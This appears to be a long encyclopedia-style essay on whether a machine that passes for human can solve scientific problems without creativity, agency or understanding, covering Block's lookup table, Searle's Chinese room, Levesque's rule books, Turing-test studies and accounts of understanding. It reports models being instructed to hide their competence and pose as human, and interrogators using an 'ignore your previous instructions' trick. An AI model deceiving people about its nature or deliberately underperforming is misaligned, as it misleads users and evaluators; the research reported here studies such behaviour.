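# Can a machine that passes for human solve scientific problems without creativity, agency or understanding?

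## What the question asks and the terms it uses

Whether a machine can solve scientific problems without creativity, agency or understanding is a question in the philosophy of mind and philosophy of science. It became practical in the 2020s, when companies began to sell language models. These are computer systems that learn from huge amounts of text, converse fluently and answer hard scientific questions correctly.

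In people, understanding, creativity and agency occur together. A chemist who works out why a catalyst has stopped working can usually explain the answer, had to think of a possibility that colleagues had missed, and took up the problem because the answer mattered. When every scientist was a person, it made little difference which of the three was responsible for the solution. A machine might give the right answer and discuss it so naturally that everyone takes it for a person, yet have no grasp of the chemistry, no ideas of its own and no reason to care.

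Descartes could conceive of a machine that imitated human behaviour, but not of one that gave "an appropriately meaningful answer to whatever is said in its presence". *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) opens its survey of the modern debate with this passage. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines think with a test of whether a person, conversing only in text, can tell the machine from a human being. Both men looked to conversation for evidence of a mind. Whether a machine can solve scientific problems, and what goes on inside it when it does, are further questions.

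### Competence, understanding, creativity and agency

Competence here means reliably producing correct answers to problems of some kind, however the answers come about. A pocket calculator is competent at long division in this sense. Cognitive scientists use the word more strictly. As Millière and Buckner explain, they call what a system does on a test its performance, and they call the underlying capacity its competence. Performance is only evidence of competence, and that evidence can be overturned. The looser definition used here still requires reliability. Suppose a model scores well on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for scoring and comparing models) because the questions were in its training text, and then fails when someone rewords them. It is not competent at that kind of problem in either sense.

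A machine is human-passing if it can hold a conversation that judges cannot tell apart from a person's. Whether it passes depends on the judges as well as the machine.

Understanding is grasping how and why something is so. One student may have only memorised that ice floats, while another knows that water expands as it freezes and can work out what would happen to a pond in winter if it did not. Philosophers disagree about whether the second student's understanding is an ability to explain and to answer what-if questions, an internal model of the subject, or a conscious state. If it is an ability, a machine that explains well enough and answers enough what-if questions has it, but if it is a conscious state, no number of correct answers could settle whether the machine understands.

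Creativity, in the ordinary sense, is producing ideas that are both new and valuable. The physicist David Deutsch reserves the word for creating new explanations, so the same machine can be creative in one sense but not the other. The blogger Richard Meadows, who leans on Deutsch's sense, later regretted using the word. In Deep Dish's *Highlights From the Comments on AI Doom*, he concedes that by everyday standards it has become absurd to call AI uncreative, since it writes better poetry and music than almost anyone. He still doubts that a model trained on no music later than the sixteenth century would invent major-minor tonality.

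Agency is acting in pursuit of goals. In its weakest form, the goal comes from outside, as when a programmer sets a chess program to win. In its strongest form, the agent chooses its own goals and has something at stake in reaching them. According to Millière and Buckner, Patrick Butlin counts a system as an agent if it can learn to select actions that help it reach a goal over several steps. For a system to have desires, he also requires that it use its goals in practical reasoning and have acquired a coherent set of them through learning. Leonard Dung treats agency as having several dimensions, so a system can score high on goal-directedness and low on autonomy. Dung's approach has an advantage because familiar cases don't fit on a single scale. For example, a chess program looks many moves ahead but has nothing at stake, unlike an amoeba, which can die but chooses none of its goals.

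### Three attributes and their combinations

In a 2025 essay on the blog Deep Dish, Meadows classifies minds by three "near-independent" attributes that arguments about AI tend to conflate. Intelligence is the ability to solve a broad range of problems. Agency is thinking and acting in pursuit of one's own goals. Creativity, in Deutsch's sense, is the ability to come up with new explanatory knowledge. Meadows contrasts a calculator, which instantly solves problems that few people could do in their heads but pursues no goals, with an amoeba, which follows chemical gradients towards food but has almost no intelligence.

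Three attributes, each present or absent, allow eight combinations.

| Solves a broad range of problems | Agency | Creates new explanations | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | A rock; a calculator, whose range is narrow |
| No | Yes | No | An amoeba |
| Yes | No | No | A language model, as Meadows saw it in 2025 |
| Yes | Yes | No | The cleverest nonhuman animals |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | A person |
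| Yes | No | Yes | No known case: a machine that explains new things and pursues nothing |
| No | Yes or no | Yes | No known case (two combinations) |

The last row is empty because, in Deutsch's view, whatever can explain one thing can in principle explain anything explicable, so a creative but narrow mind would be unstable at best. This is also why the attributes are only "near" independent. Meadows grants in a footnote that creativity is part of what lets humans solve a broader range of problems than other systems do. If breadth depends partly on creativity, there may be problems that a machine in the third row can't solve, and the dispute becomes whether scientific problems are among them.

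Placing language models in the third row is contested. Meadows puts them there because he thinks they have nothing at stake and cannot explain anything new. The table has no column for understanding. Meadows thinks that denying understanding to the models of 2025 badly distorts the word's meaning, and that being alive or conscious is a separate matter from understanding.

### Three senses of "can"

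The claim that a machine can do science without creativity, agency or understanding may mean that the description involves no contradiction (logical possibility), that some machine could do it with an obtainable amount of matter, energy and time (physical feasibility), or that existing systems do it. If an existing system does it, it is physically feasible, and anything physically feasible is logically possible. The reverse does not follow, because a logically possible machine may not be feasible, and a feasible one may not have been built.

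According to a theorem that often comes up in these arguments, neural networks are universal approximators, meaning that for any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs, some network comes as close to it as one likes. If we regard a scientist's brain as a function from sensory input to speech and action, it seems to follow that some network would match the scientist. Ben Chugg of the podcast *Increments*, whose reply appears in Deep Dish's collection of comments, accepts the theorem but denies that it bears on practice, because the network will often have to be exponentially large and we can't infer anything from its existence about the networks that companies are building.

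A crude construction shows how large "exponentially" can be. It divides the range of each input into ten steps and gives every combination of steps its own unit, so two inputs take 100 units and a hundred inputs take 10^100, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. Better constructions need far fewer units for many functions, so the theorem leaves open whether an artificial scientist is feasible. Even if a compact network exists, training might never find it. It would also be a mistake to conclude that no machine could pass a test because this year's models fail it, since their failure is only weak evidence about what any machine could do.

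### How developers make a language model

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical weight. Developers break text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and train the network to give a probability to every token that might come next, given all those before it:

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that followed. A probability of 0.5 gives an error of about 0.69, a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6, and a probability of 1 gives zero. An optimisation algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to shrink the error, across a body of text that often runs to trillions of words. To generate text, the trained network produces a likely next token, adds it to the sequence and starts over with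 the longer sequence.

This stage, pretraining, yields what Millière and Buckner call a highly capable but hardly useful completion engine. It continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good responses, and then on people's rankings of its outputs. *2025 LLM Year in Review* (Karpathy, 2025) describes those steps as the stable recipe in all the laboratories at the start of 2025. During that year, the laboratories added another major stage, reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

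Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. Given a mathematics problem, the model produces many attempts, each with long working and an answer. A program compares the answers with the correct one or, for a coding task, runs the code against tests. Training then makes the sequences of tokens in the successful attempts more probable and those in the failures less so. Nobody has to show the model how to reach the answer. Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), says that models learned to break problems into intermediate calculations and to go back and forth until something worked, strategies that look to people like reasoning. He adds that reinforcement learning gave so much capability for its cost that laboratories used computing power for it that they had meant for pretraining, and that most of the progress of 2025 came from longer runs of it on models of about the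 same size as before.

"It only predicts the next word" is a poor description of a current model. Millière and Buckner call the inference behind it the redescription fallacy. The description leaves out the later stages of training, and the objective a system was trained on does not fully account for what the system does. Natural selection shaped animals to reproduce, but they do many other things too. Whether a model reasons or understands still has to be investigated, because avoiding the fallacy does not establish either.

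### Imitating people and solving what they have not solved

A perfect imitator of human text would make a disappointing mathematician. Given a conjecture that nobody has proved, it would continue as people have continued, with a failed attempt or a remark that the problem is open. Predicting the next token and predicting reality often give the same result, as Meadows points out, and they come apart where the training data are wrong or incomplete. Research happens in exactly those places. (The contrast is not absolute. Predicting the next line in a table of measurements takes more than a knack for sounding human, and a network may do it best by forming a world model, an internal representation that mirrors the structure of what it makes predictions about.)

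Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks rewards answers that pass a check, whether or not a person would ever have written them, so human ability doesn't limit performance. Many problem-solving systems have a proposer that suggests answers and a separate checker that tests them. In mathematics, the checker can be a program that reads a formal proof, which is written so that software can verify every step, usually in a language called Lean. Choosing a new research direction has no such checker. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report by *MIT Technology Review*, gives this choice as an example of work where reinforcement learning is hard to apply because success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

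Experiments with Turing's test also separate passing for human from solving scientific problems. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* describes a study of nearly 500 people in which an interrogator chatted by text with a person and a machine at once for five minutes (fifteen in a replication), then had to pick the person. Interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a particular character, and 36% of the time without those instructions. They picked GPT-4o, a capable general model of 2024, 21% of the time, and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s that cannot solve scientific problems, 23% of the time. Ben Bergen, one of the researchers, said that the successful models won by making mistakes as a human would, and that this was not the mathematical and logical ability he thinks Turing had in mind.

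Passing can even require hiding competence. For a test in Finnish, Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, asked ChatGPT 5.2 to write its own instructions for posing as a person. The instructions included a warning against understanding everything too quickly and perfectly. In the end, 17 of 36 judges identified the human correctly, 16 chose wrongly and three were undecided. With so few judges, the experiment could have missed a moderate ability to tell the two apart. Sixteen of the 36 gave colloquial Finnish as a reason for thinking the author was human. They did so in 23 exchanges altogether and were right in two of them. Segersven and Henttonen conclude that the test measures credible membership of a particular social world rather than a general ability to think.

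### Where models stand in December 2026

The chatbots of 2023 replied immediately and soon lost track of long tasks. Current models work at length before they answer, write and run programs, and can work through many steps with little supervision. *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes* (Willison, 2026) dates this change to November 2025, especially for coding.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a task by how long a human expert needs for it. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task at which it succeeds about half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the time horizon on software tasks at about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The uncertainty range for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test suite had few tasks that long. Newer models have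 since overtaken both. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues) reported that abilities relevant to AI research were still improving fast and getting harder to measure. In the same month, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis (Williams, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026; Euronews, *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time*, 2026).

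The same models do less well at work that calls for judgment. According to Newsroom America, METR asked some of them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful; the models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of the six, including the two that rank highest on Epoch's index of capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

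## Answering from a table or a rule book

The performance of current models doesn't settle whether correct answers require any thought. The strongest case that they don't comes from two thought experiments from around 1980, one about a machine that looks up every reply in a table and the other about a person who follows rules for symbols he can't read. Both are arguments about logical possibility, the weakest of the three senses of "can". Much of the later debate is about whether we can learn anything from them about machines that somebody could build.

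### Block's machine

Many behaviourists and AI researchers counted a system as intelligent if it passed Turing's test. The philosopher Ned Block thought that this made intelligence depend on how gullible the judges were. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), he improved his opponents' definition before attacking it, so that intelligence became the capacity to give sensible replies to any sequence of remarks. (By "intelligence" Block means having thought or reason, not the cleverness in which people differ.) He then described a machine that has this capacity but, he thinks, no intelligence.

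Two people can type only so much in an hour, so the set of all possible hour-long typed conversations is finite, though enormous. A team of programmers goes through the set and keeps every conversation in which the second speaker's replies all make sense. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might imagine what one person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha, would say. The machine stores the conversations they keep. When an interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the interrogator answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and types the fourth sentence of one of them. It continues this way until the hour is up.

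The machine gives a sensible reply to whatever the interrogator types, so it counts as intelligent under the definition, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If he is right, two systems could behave alike in every actual and possible situation while only one of them thinks, because they process information differently. Block calls this doctrine psychologism. It doesn't require all thinkers to work as humans do. He imagines Martians who trade with us and enjoy our films but have quite different psychological mechanisms, and says it would be chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. His argument excludes only processing as simple as retrieval from a list.

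One response is that the conversation displays the intelligence of whoever wrote the table, and Block agrees. If the machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun and included it. But a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems could give replies that its makers never thought of, so not every program merely displays the intelligence of its programmers. Block compares his machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The man plays brilliantly on both boards, but his play is no evidence of his own ability. In a footnote, Block adds that the machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come into existence by a cosmic accident, with no programmers, because its processing would still be of the most elementary sort.

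The computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, questions whether the table is as mindless as it looks. If an actor plays Aunt Bertha live, the judge is plainly talking to a person. Suppose instead that many actors each record a reply to one possible next remark, and the judge hears the recording that fits. The actors then record replies two remarks ahead, then three, until they have recorded the whole table in advance. McDermott sees no point in this series at which the judge stops talking to people, so he would disqualify a table written by people as a delayed message from them.

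He then suggests that the table could be made another way. If psychologists one day write a program that models Aunt Bertha's mind, automatic transformations could turn it into a table that gives the same replies, much as programmers store results in advance to make software faster. McDermott argues that we should grant the table any mental states we would grant the model, because the table is the same program optimised for one hour of use. This argument is less convincing, because filling in the table means working out the model's reply to every possible remark, so any thinking may have finished before the conversation began. But McDermott is right that the simplicity of the lookup doesn't settle whether the table has mental states, since the table itself is very complex.

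### The Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, made the much broader claim that no program is enough for understanding. He was responding to work by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale, whose programs answered questions about short stories. If a story said that a man was served a burnt hamburger and stormed out without paying, a program could answer that he had not eaten it, although the story never said so. Some researchers held that such a program literally understands the story.

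Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which symbols to hand out in response to which others, and he identifies the symbols by shape alone. Without his knowledge, the people outside call one batch a story and another batch questions, and they call what he hands back answers. The rules are so good that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. He also answers English questions about English stories in the ordinary way. The people outside find both sets of answers equally good, but he understands only the English.

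The argument then runs as follows.

1. In the room, Searle does everything that a computer does in running the program.
2. He does not come to understand Chinese by doing it.
3. Running that program is therefore not enough for understanding Chinese.
4. The same goes for any other program, because a person could follow its rules without knowing what the symbols mean.
5. So no program is enough, by itself, for understanding.

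Searle accepts that machines can think, since he regards the brain as one. He holds that brains produce understanding through their biological properties, roughly as plants carry out photosynthesis, whereas a program consists only of formal steps that any suitable material could carry out.

Defenders of AI most often answer with the systems reply. They argue that the whole system of man, rules, scratch paper and stored symbols understands Chinese, and that Searle is only its processor, which nobody expects to understand anything. Searle responds that he could memorise the rules and symbols, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The system would then be part of him, and since he would still understand no Chinese, neither would the system.

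That inference is doubtful, because part of a person can do things that the person can't. The visual system judges distance from small differences between the images in the two eyes, even if the person knows no geometry. A defender of the systems reply can say that the man who has memorised the rules contains two subsystems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. According to Searle, the two are not remotely alike, because the English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that one squiggle follows another. But this assumes an answer to the question in dispute, which is whether the Chinese subsystem knows what its symbols refer to. Searle complains in turn that defenders of the systems reply beg the question by insisting that the system must understand. Both complaints seem fair, and the thought experiment provides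 no further evidence to settle the dispute.

Other critics change the program or its surroundings. Some have the computer control a robot with a camera and limbs, so that its symbols have causal connections to real hamburgers. Searle replies that if he were inside the robot, with some symbols coming from the camera and others moving the legs, he would still have no idea what any of them meant. Other critics have the program simulate every nerve firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. In reply, Searle imagines a man who opens and closes valves in a system of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse, and says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. Block, by contrast, thinks that some systems with a symbol-shuffling person inside would be intelligent, provided that the causal relations among their states mirrored those among ours.

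Critics ask Searle how we know that other people understand, if not by their behaviour. He replies that he is asking what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we know that they do. He accepts that if a robot behaved just like us, we could not resist crediting it with a mind until we learned that a program accounted for its behaviour.

Searle accepts that the room answers questions as well as a native speaker does. If the speaker is a chemist, the room answers chemistry questions as well as the chemist. If his argument works, every competent program lacks understanding. Whether it works depends partly on what understanding is. Anyone who takes understanding to be an ability will say that the room understands, since it can do whatever the chemist can do in conversation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* also describes a middle position,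 that running a program might create understanding without creating consciousness.

### The size of the table

A text of 500 characters is about 90 words long. With 26 letters and a space, there are 27 choices for each character, so the number of possible texts is

27⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 10^716

Nearly all of them are gibberish. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of information, the equivalent of a choice between two equally likely options. Allowing for this leaves about

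2⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 3 × 10^150

plausible texts. With roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe, each atom would have to store more than 10^70 of them. An hour of conversation is far worse. Block himself considers an estimate of 10^15 meaningful twenty-word sentences, with a hundred of them in an hour, which makes 10^1500 conversations. McDermott lets the judge type almost any string of common words, sensible or not. He gets about 10^367 possible remarks of up to 500 characters, and around 10^17,500 positions in a conversation of roughly fifty exchanges.

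Block answers that the table need only be logically possible, because the behaviourists were offering an account of what intelligence is, and a single conceivable counterexample refutes such an account. He also speculates that if matter were infinitely divisible, the table might fit inside a head. According to McDermott, Copeland and Proudfoot deny that Turing was offering a definition. In their view, Turing needed only to claim that whatever passes the test in the actual world thinks, and a table that cannot exist is not a counterexample to that claim.

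In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), the computer scientist Hector Levesque considers a task simple enough that we could write the rule book for it. A person who can't add sits in a room and receives lists of twenty ten-digit numbers. Book A contains every answer. The reader turns to the chapter for the first number, the section for the second, and so on down through twenty levels to the sum. Each number has 10^10 possible values, so the book needs (10^10)^20 = 10^200 entries. Levesque agrees with Searle that a person who used Book A would not be adding, but a book that large cannot exist. A partial copy with 10^20 entries, which he puts at the limit of what anyone could build, would have a 10^-180 chance of containing a randomly chosen list.

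Book B is the size of a pamphlet. It has a table of the sums of single digits, with 100 entries, and four short procedures:

- look up the sum of two digits;
- add a digit to a three-digit number, using three lookups;
- run down a column of twenty digits, keeping a total;
- take the ten columns from right to left, writing down the last digit of each total and carrying the rest to the next column.

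With a hundred entries and 600 lookups, Book B gives the same answers as a table of 10^200 entries. Levesque holds that anyone who learns Book B has learned to add such lists. He thinks the same would be true of any book for the task that was small enough to exist, however odd its method. Searle's answer to the systems reply assumes that he could memorise the rules and still not know Chinese. Levesque objects that this depends on what the rules are. He argues that if nobody can fake sums of twenty numbers, it is ludicrous to suppose that somebody could fake unlimited conversation in Chinese.

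The step from sums to Chinese is only an analogy, and Levesque admits that nobody knows what a rule book for Chinese would contain. He also concedes, more importantly for science, that someone who has memorised Book B may never have heard of addition and need not connect the marks with counting or even with numbers. Such a person is competent at addition but could not explain why the carried digits move to the left. Such competence does not require an impossible table, and a pocket calculator is an everyday example.

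The size argument is sound. A system with fewer stored parts than there are questions must use the same parts for many questions, and it can do this reliably only if the questions share some structure that it exploits. In McDermott's example, a judge says "My name is Pradeep" and later asks the machine to repeat the name. A table needs a separate branch for every name, while a program can handle them all with one memory slot. Some philosophers count this kind of compression as part of understanding.

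Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, thought that the task of intelligence was to avoid an exponential explosion of search. Daniel Dennett proposed adding this to the definition of intelligence, so that a system is intelligent if it responds sensibly without such an explosion. Block replies that the amendment concedes his main point, because it makes intelligence depend on what happens inside the system. He also doubts that the amendment is enough. He imagines a computer that calculates the path of every particle in a philosopher's body to work out what the philosopher would type. The computer solves the same equations repeatedly, so it need not be bigger to handle a longer conversation, but it is arguably computing trajectories rather than doing philosophy.

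### Tables and unsolved problems

Block's machine has to give sensible answers, but they don't have to be correct. If a judge had asked Aunt Bertha in 1981 whether the Riemann hypothesis was true, she could have said she had no idea without being taken for a machine. A table for solving scientific problems would need correct answers, and something would have to supply them.

If people fill in the table, they must solve each problem first, and the table stores their solutions as a library does. When Block's machine makes a pun, a programmer thought of the pun, and if the table contained the cure for a disease, one of the programmers would have discovered the cure. Many entries would require evidence as well as imagination. Before anyone could write down whether a compound slows tumour growth, somebody would have to test it or work it out from a theory that rests on other tests.

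The exception is a table that happens to be right by luck. McDermott points out that if a table for Aunt Bertha could come into existence by accident, so could one that gives a proof or a counterexample for every mathematical conjecture of interest to humans. Such a table is logically possible, and it would count as competent because it would always give the right answer, but the chance of one arising physically is negligible. A random table of answers to just 300 yes-or-no questions has one chance in 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, of being entirely right. If the entries were answers without proofs, we would also have no reason to believe them until we had checked them in some other way.

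None of this refutes Block's claim that a capacity for intelligent behaviour does not guarantee thought. The lucky table supports that claim as well for scientific behaviour as for conversation. But his machine can't serve as a model of how a mindless system might make discoveries, because the problems were solved by whatever process found the answers in the table. We have to ask whether that earlier process needed understanding. It need not have been a person, since a program that tries one proof after another and keeps whatever a checker accepts could add entries that nobody had thought of.

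A rule book is less limited than a table of answers. Following Book B gives the right total for a list of numbers that no one has ever added, because the book contains a method for adding. Searle's room can also produce answers that it doesn't already contain, so it is a better model of a computer doing science than Block's machine. However, addition has a known method, and research problems often don't.

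Language models are not tables of answers either. Millière and Buckner note that the models memorise some of their training text word for word, but can memorise only a limited amount and produce text that appears nowhere in the training data. New text need not contain a discovery, so Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude in November 2026, reported in the previous section, is better evidence, because no training text contained a proof to copy.

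### Controlled Turing tests

Block and Searle both assumed a machine that could pass for a person. Cognitive scientists have since tested real machines. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) describes the study behind the San Diego results in the previous section. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 undergraduates and, as a replication, 158 paid participants from the online service Prolific. They analysed 1,023 games, in each of which an interrogator chose between one person and one machine. A machine passed if interrogators chose it as the human at a rate not significantly below the 50% expected from guessing.

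The percentages show how often interrogators took the machine for the human.

| Machine | Told to adopt a persona | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Yes | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | No | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | No | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Failing to find a difference is weak evidence that none exists, since careless judges would also score 50%. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to check for this, and interrogators usually spotted it. With a persona, GPT-4.5 was judged human significantly more than 50% of the time in both groups, so its result does not depend on a failure to find a difference. The result for LLaMa, a model from Meta, is less certain. Its 108 games with undergraduates are compatible with a true rate of being judged human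 from about 36% to 55%, so the students may have had some ability to recognise it.

The persona was a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who usually answers in fewer than five words and never ends a sentence with a full stop. The instructions included the line "You do not have expansive world knowledge, and don't pretend to." Block credits a programmer with the pun, but the researchers here have a weaker claim to credit for the pass, because they wrote a page of instructions and none of the replies. Jones and Bergen also see little point in separating the prompt's contribution from the model's, because developers could train a model to behave this way without instructions.

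Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and asked about such things as opinions, emotions and experiences in 50%. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When they explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned linguistic style (27%) or the flow of the conversation (23%). They were most accurate when they said something strange to see how the witness would react, or tried a trick such as telling it to ignore its previous instructions. Errors and gaps in knowledge were among the best clues that a witness was human. Interrogators who knew more about language models, or used chatbots more often, were not consistently more accurate.

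Later tests have extended the conversation to fifteen minutes and tried it in Finnish. Millière and Buckner wrote in 2026 that language models reliably pass short controlled tests. Jones and Bergen suggest that experts in AI or psychology, or judges rewarded for being right, might do better than the judges in their own study.

Passing shows that a machine can be mistaken for a person in a short chat with a stranger. It is poor evidence that the machine has or lacks scientific ability. The median game had eight messages, few interrogators asked about anything technical, and the winning model had instructions not to seem knowledgeable. A longer test with scientists as judges would require more knowledge, but the machine would still only have to match the person it was compared with. Hardly anyone can solve an open research problem during an interview, so the judges would probably recognize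 a machine that did.

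## What understanding is and how to look for it inside a model

Any question-answering machine small enough to exist must exploit the structure of the questions. Whether that amounts to understanding depends on what understanding is, and philosophers have at least four accounts of it. Competence without understanding is easy to imagine under some of these accounts, but under another, broad enough competence is understanding. Block and Searle had to imagine the insides of their machines, whereas researchers can now measure and change what happens inside a trained network.

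### Ability, explanation and experience

The philosopher of science Henk de Regt treats understanding as a skill. Scientists understand a phenomenon when they can use a theory to explain and predict it, which takes more than having the theory written down. Someone who can use the kinetic theory of gases sees at once that heating a sealed can will raise the pressure inside, because faster molecules hit the walls harder and more often. Other philosophers emphasize the ability to answer what-if questions, such as what would happen to the pressure if half the gas leaked out. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, cite Robert Brandom for the purest version of the skill view, in which understanding mathematics is nothing more than mastering its moves. Brandom advises students to practise and not to wait for an "inner light".

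If understanding is an ability, a machine can have it and examiners can test for it. Competence at one narrow kind of problem is not enough. Someone who has only memorised Levesque's Book B, for example, could not say how to add in base eight. But the gap between competence and understanding shrinks as the kind of problem gets wider. On this account, a machine that reliably answered every question in chemistry, including what-if questions, would understand chemistry by definition.

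Queloz and Beckmann think that this confuses competence with understanding, which we have reason to distinguish. Competence depends on what people succeed in doing, and understanding on how their minds are organised. Two students can get the same marks even if one has learned the answers by heart. We ask which one understands because we want to know how each will do on new questions. On this view, understanding is one possible reason why a competence holds up in unfamiliar conditions, but there are others. Achilles, for example, was reliably good at fighting mostly because of his strength and reflexes.

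Many philosophers tie understanding to explanation instead. Wei (2026), in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, uses the case of a child who has heard that faulty wiring caused a fire. The child knows why the house burned but can't explain how bad wiring starts a fire, and so does not understand why it burned. Wei builds on an earlier logic that puts the difference in symbols. Write t : φ for "t explains φ" and K for "the person knows that". Knowing why φ is true is then

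∃t K(t : φ)

and understanding why is

∃t₁ ∃t₂ K(t₂ : (t₁ : φ))

The person who understands also knows an explanation, t₂, of why the faulty wiring, t₁, explains the fire. For example, t₂ might be that a current heats a damaged wire until the insulation catches fire. The 2026 version adds a scale of increasingly demanding standards, so a schoolchild, a physics student and an astrophysicist can all understand why the Earth orbits the Sun, but to different degrees.

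On this account, a weather-forecasting network that outputs only temperatures does not understand the weather if it contains no explanations, however accurate it is. A language model is harder to classify because it will explain the forecast, and then its explanation, for as long as someone keeps asking. The account requires the model to grasp what it says, but a well-learned explanation reads the same whether or not the speaker grasps it. Further questions help, but then the evidence that the model grasps the explanation is again an ability, in this case the ability to answer questions.

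People also use the word "understanding" for an experience, such as the feeling when a proof they have checked line by line suddenly makes sense. The Chinese room argument is persuasive partly because Searle knows from his own experience that he understands no Chinese. If understanding is a conscious state, or requires one, we can't tell whether a machine understands by looking inside it any more than by reading its answers, unless we have a theory of which systems are conscious. But even in people, the feeling is a poor guide to understanding. Students can leave a lecture feeling that they have followed it and then be unable to do the exercises. Queloz and Beckmann deny that understanding is a distinctive feeling at all.

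### Understanding as compression

The mathematician Gregory Chaitin summed up a different idea as "comprehension is compression". For example, Johannes Kepler replaced two decades of the astronomer Tycho Brahe's records of planetary positions with three laws. Anyone with a few observations of Venus can use these laws to work out where it will be next month. The philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld turned the idea into an account of understanding, in which people understand something to the extent that they have a compact representation from which they can generate useful information about it.

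Computer scientists measure the length of a description in bits. Let L(D) be the length of some raw data, L(M) the length of a model, and L(D|M) the length of whatever one still has to write down once one has the model, such as starting positions and exceptions. The model compresses the data if

L(M) + L(D|M) < L(D)

The complete addition table for a dial with 113 numbers, where counting starts again from 0 after 112, has 113 × 113 = 12,769 entries. Each entry needs nearly seven bits, so the table takes about 87,000 bits. The instruction "add the two numbers, and if the total is 113 or more, subtract 113" takes about 500 bits and reproduces every entry.

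Prediction and compression are equivalent in this calculation. Recording an outcome that the model gave probability P takes −log₂ P bits, and L(D|M) is the sum of these lengths. Apart from the choice of logarithm, this is the error that pretraining reduces, so a language model is in effect a compressor of text. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argues that a model can only predict text very well by working out the reality behind it. His example is a detective story, where naming the culprit on the last page requires some grasp of who did what and who was lying.

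Queloz and Beckmann object to equating compression with understanding. A stenographer could make Brahe's catalogue much shorter by copying it into shorthand, without learning anything about planets. A program that makes .zip files shortens a text by finding repeated strings, whatever the text is about. Both exploit structure in the notation rather than in what it describes. Queloz and Beckmann therefore call compression the shadow of understanding. On their account, understanding is an internal model of the domain's structure, and this model makes prediction and compression possible.

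The objection is correct, and it means we can conclude less from the size of the table. A smaller machine might exploit structure in how people write about chemistry or astronomy, rather than structure in the subjects themselves. That would be enough to answer many questions, but it would fail on others.

The structure also doesn't have to be one that people could read. Queloz and Beckmann suggest that human understanding tends towards a few simple principles partly because people have to show others that they understand and teach what they know. Training only for accurate prediction doesn't put this pressure on a network, so they expect it to produce models that predict well and are too complex for anyone to follow. They call this opaque understanding.

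| Understanding is | What a machine would need | Can there be competence without it? |
|---|---|---|
| An ability | To use theories and answer what-if questions | Yes for a narrow kind of problem, no for all the problems of a field |
| Grasp of explanations | To grasp why an answer is right | Yes |
| A compact model of the subject | To represent the structure of the subject, not just of its notation | Yes, if the machine uses a table or exploits some other structure |
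| A conscious state | Experience | Yes, unless competence brings consciousness with it |

Looking inside a network helps most with the compact-model account, because that account makes a claim about what is there.

### Three tiers of understanding in language models

In an earlier paper, *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), the same two philosophers, Beckmann and Queloz, looked for such models in current AI. They drew on mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out which computations a trained network performs. They think understanding means seeing connections, and they divide it into three tiers. Conceptual understanding connects the many appearances of one thing. State-of-the-world understanding connects things to one another in facts, and principled understanding connects many facts under a rule.

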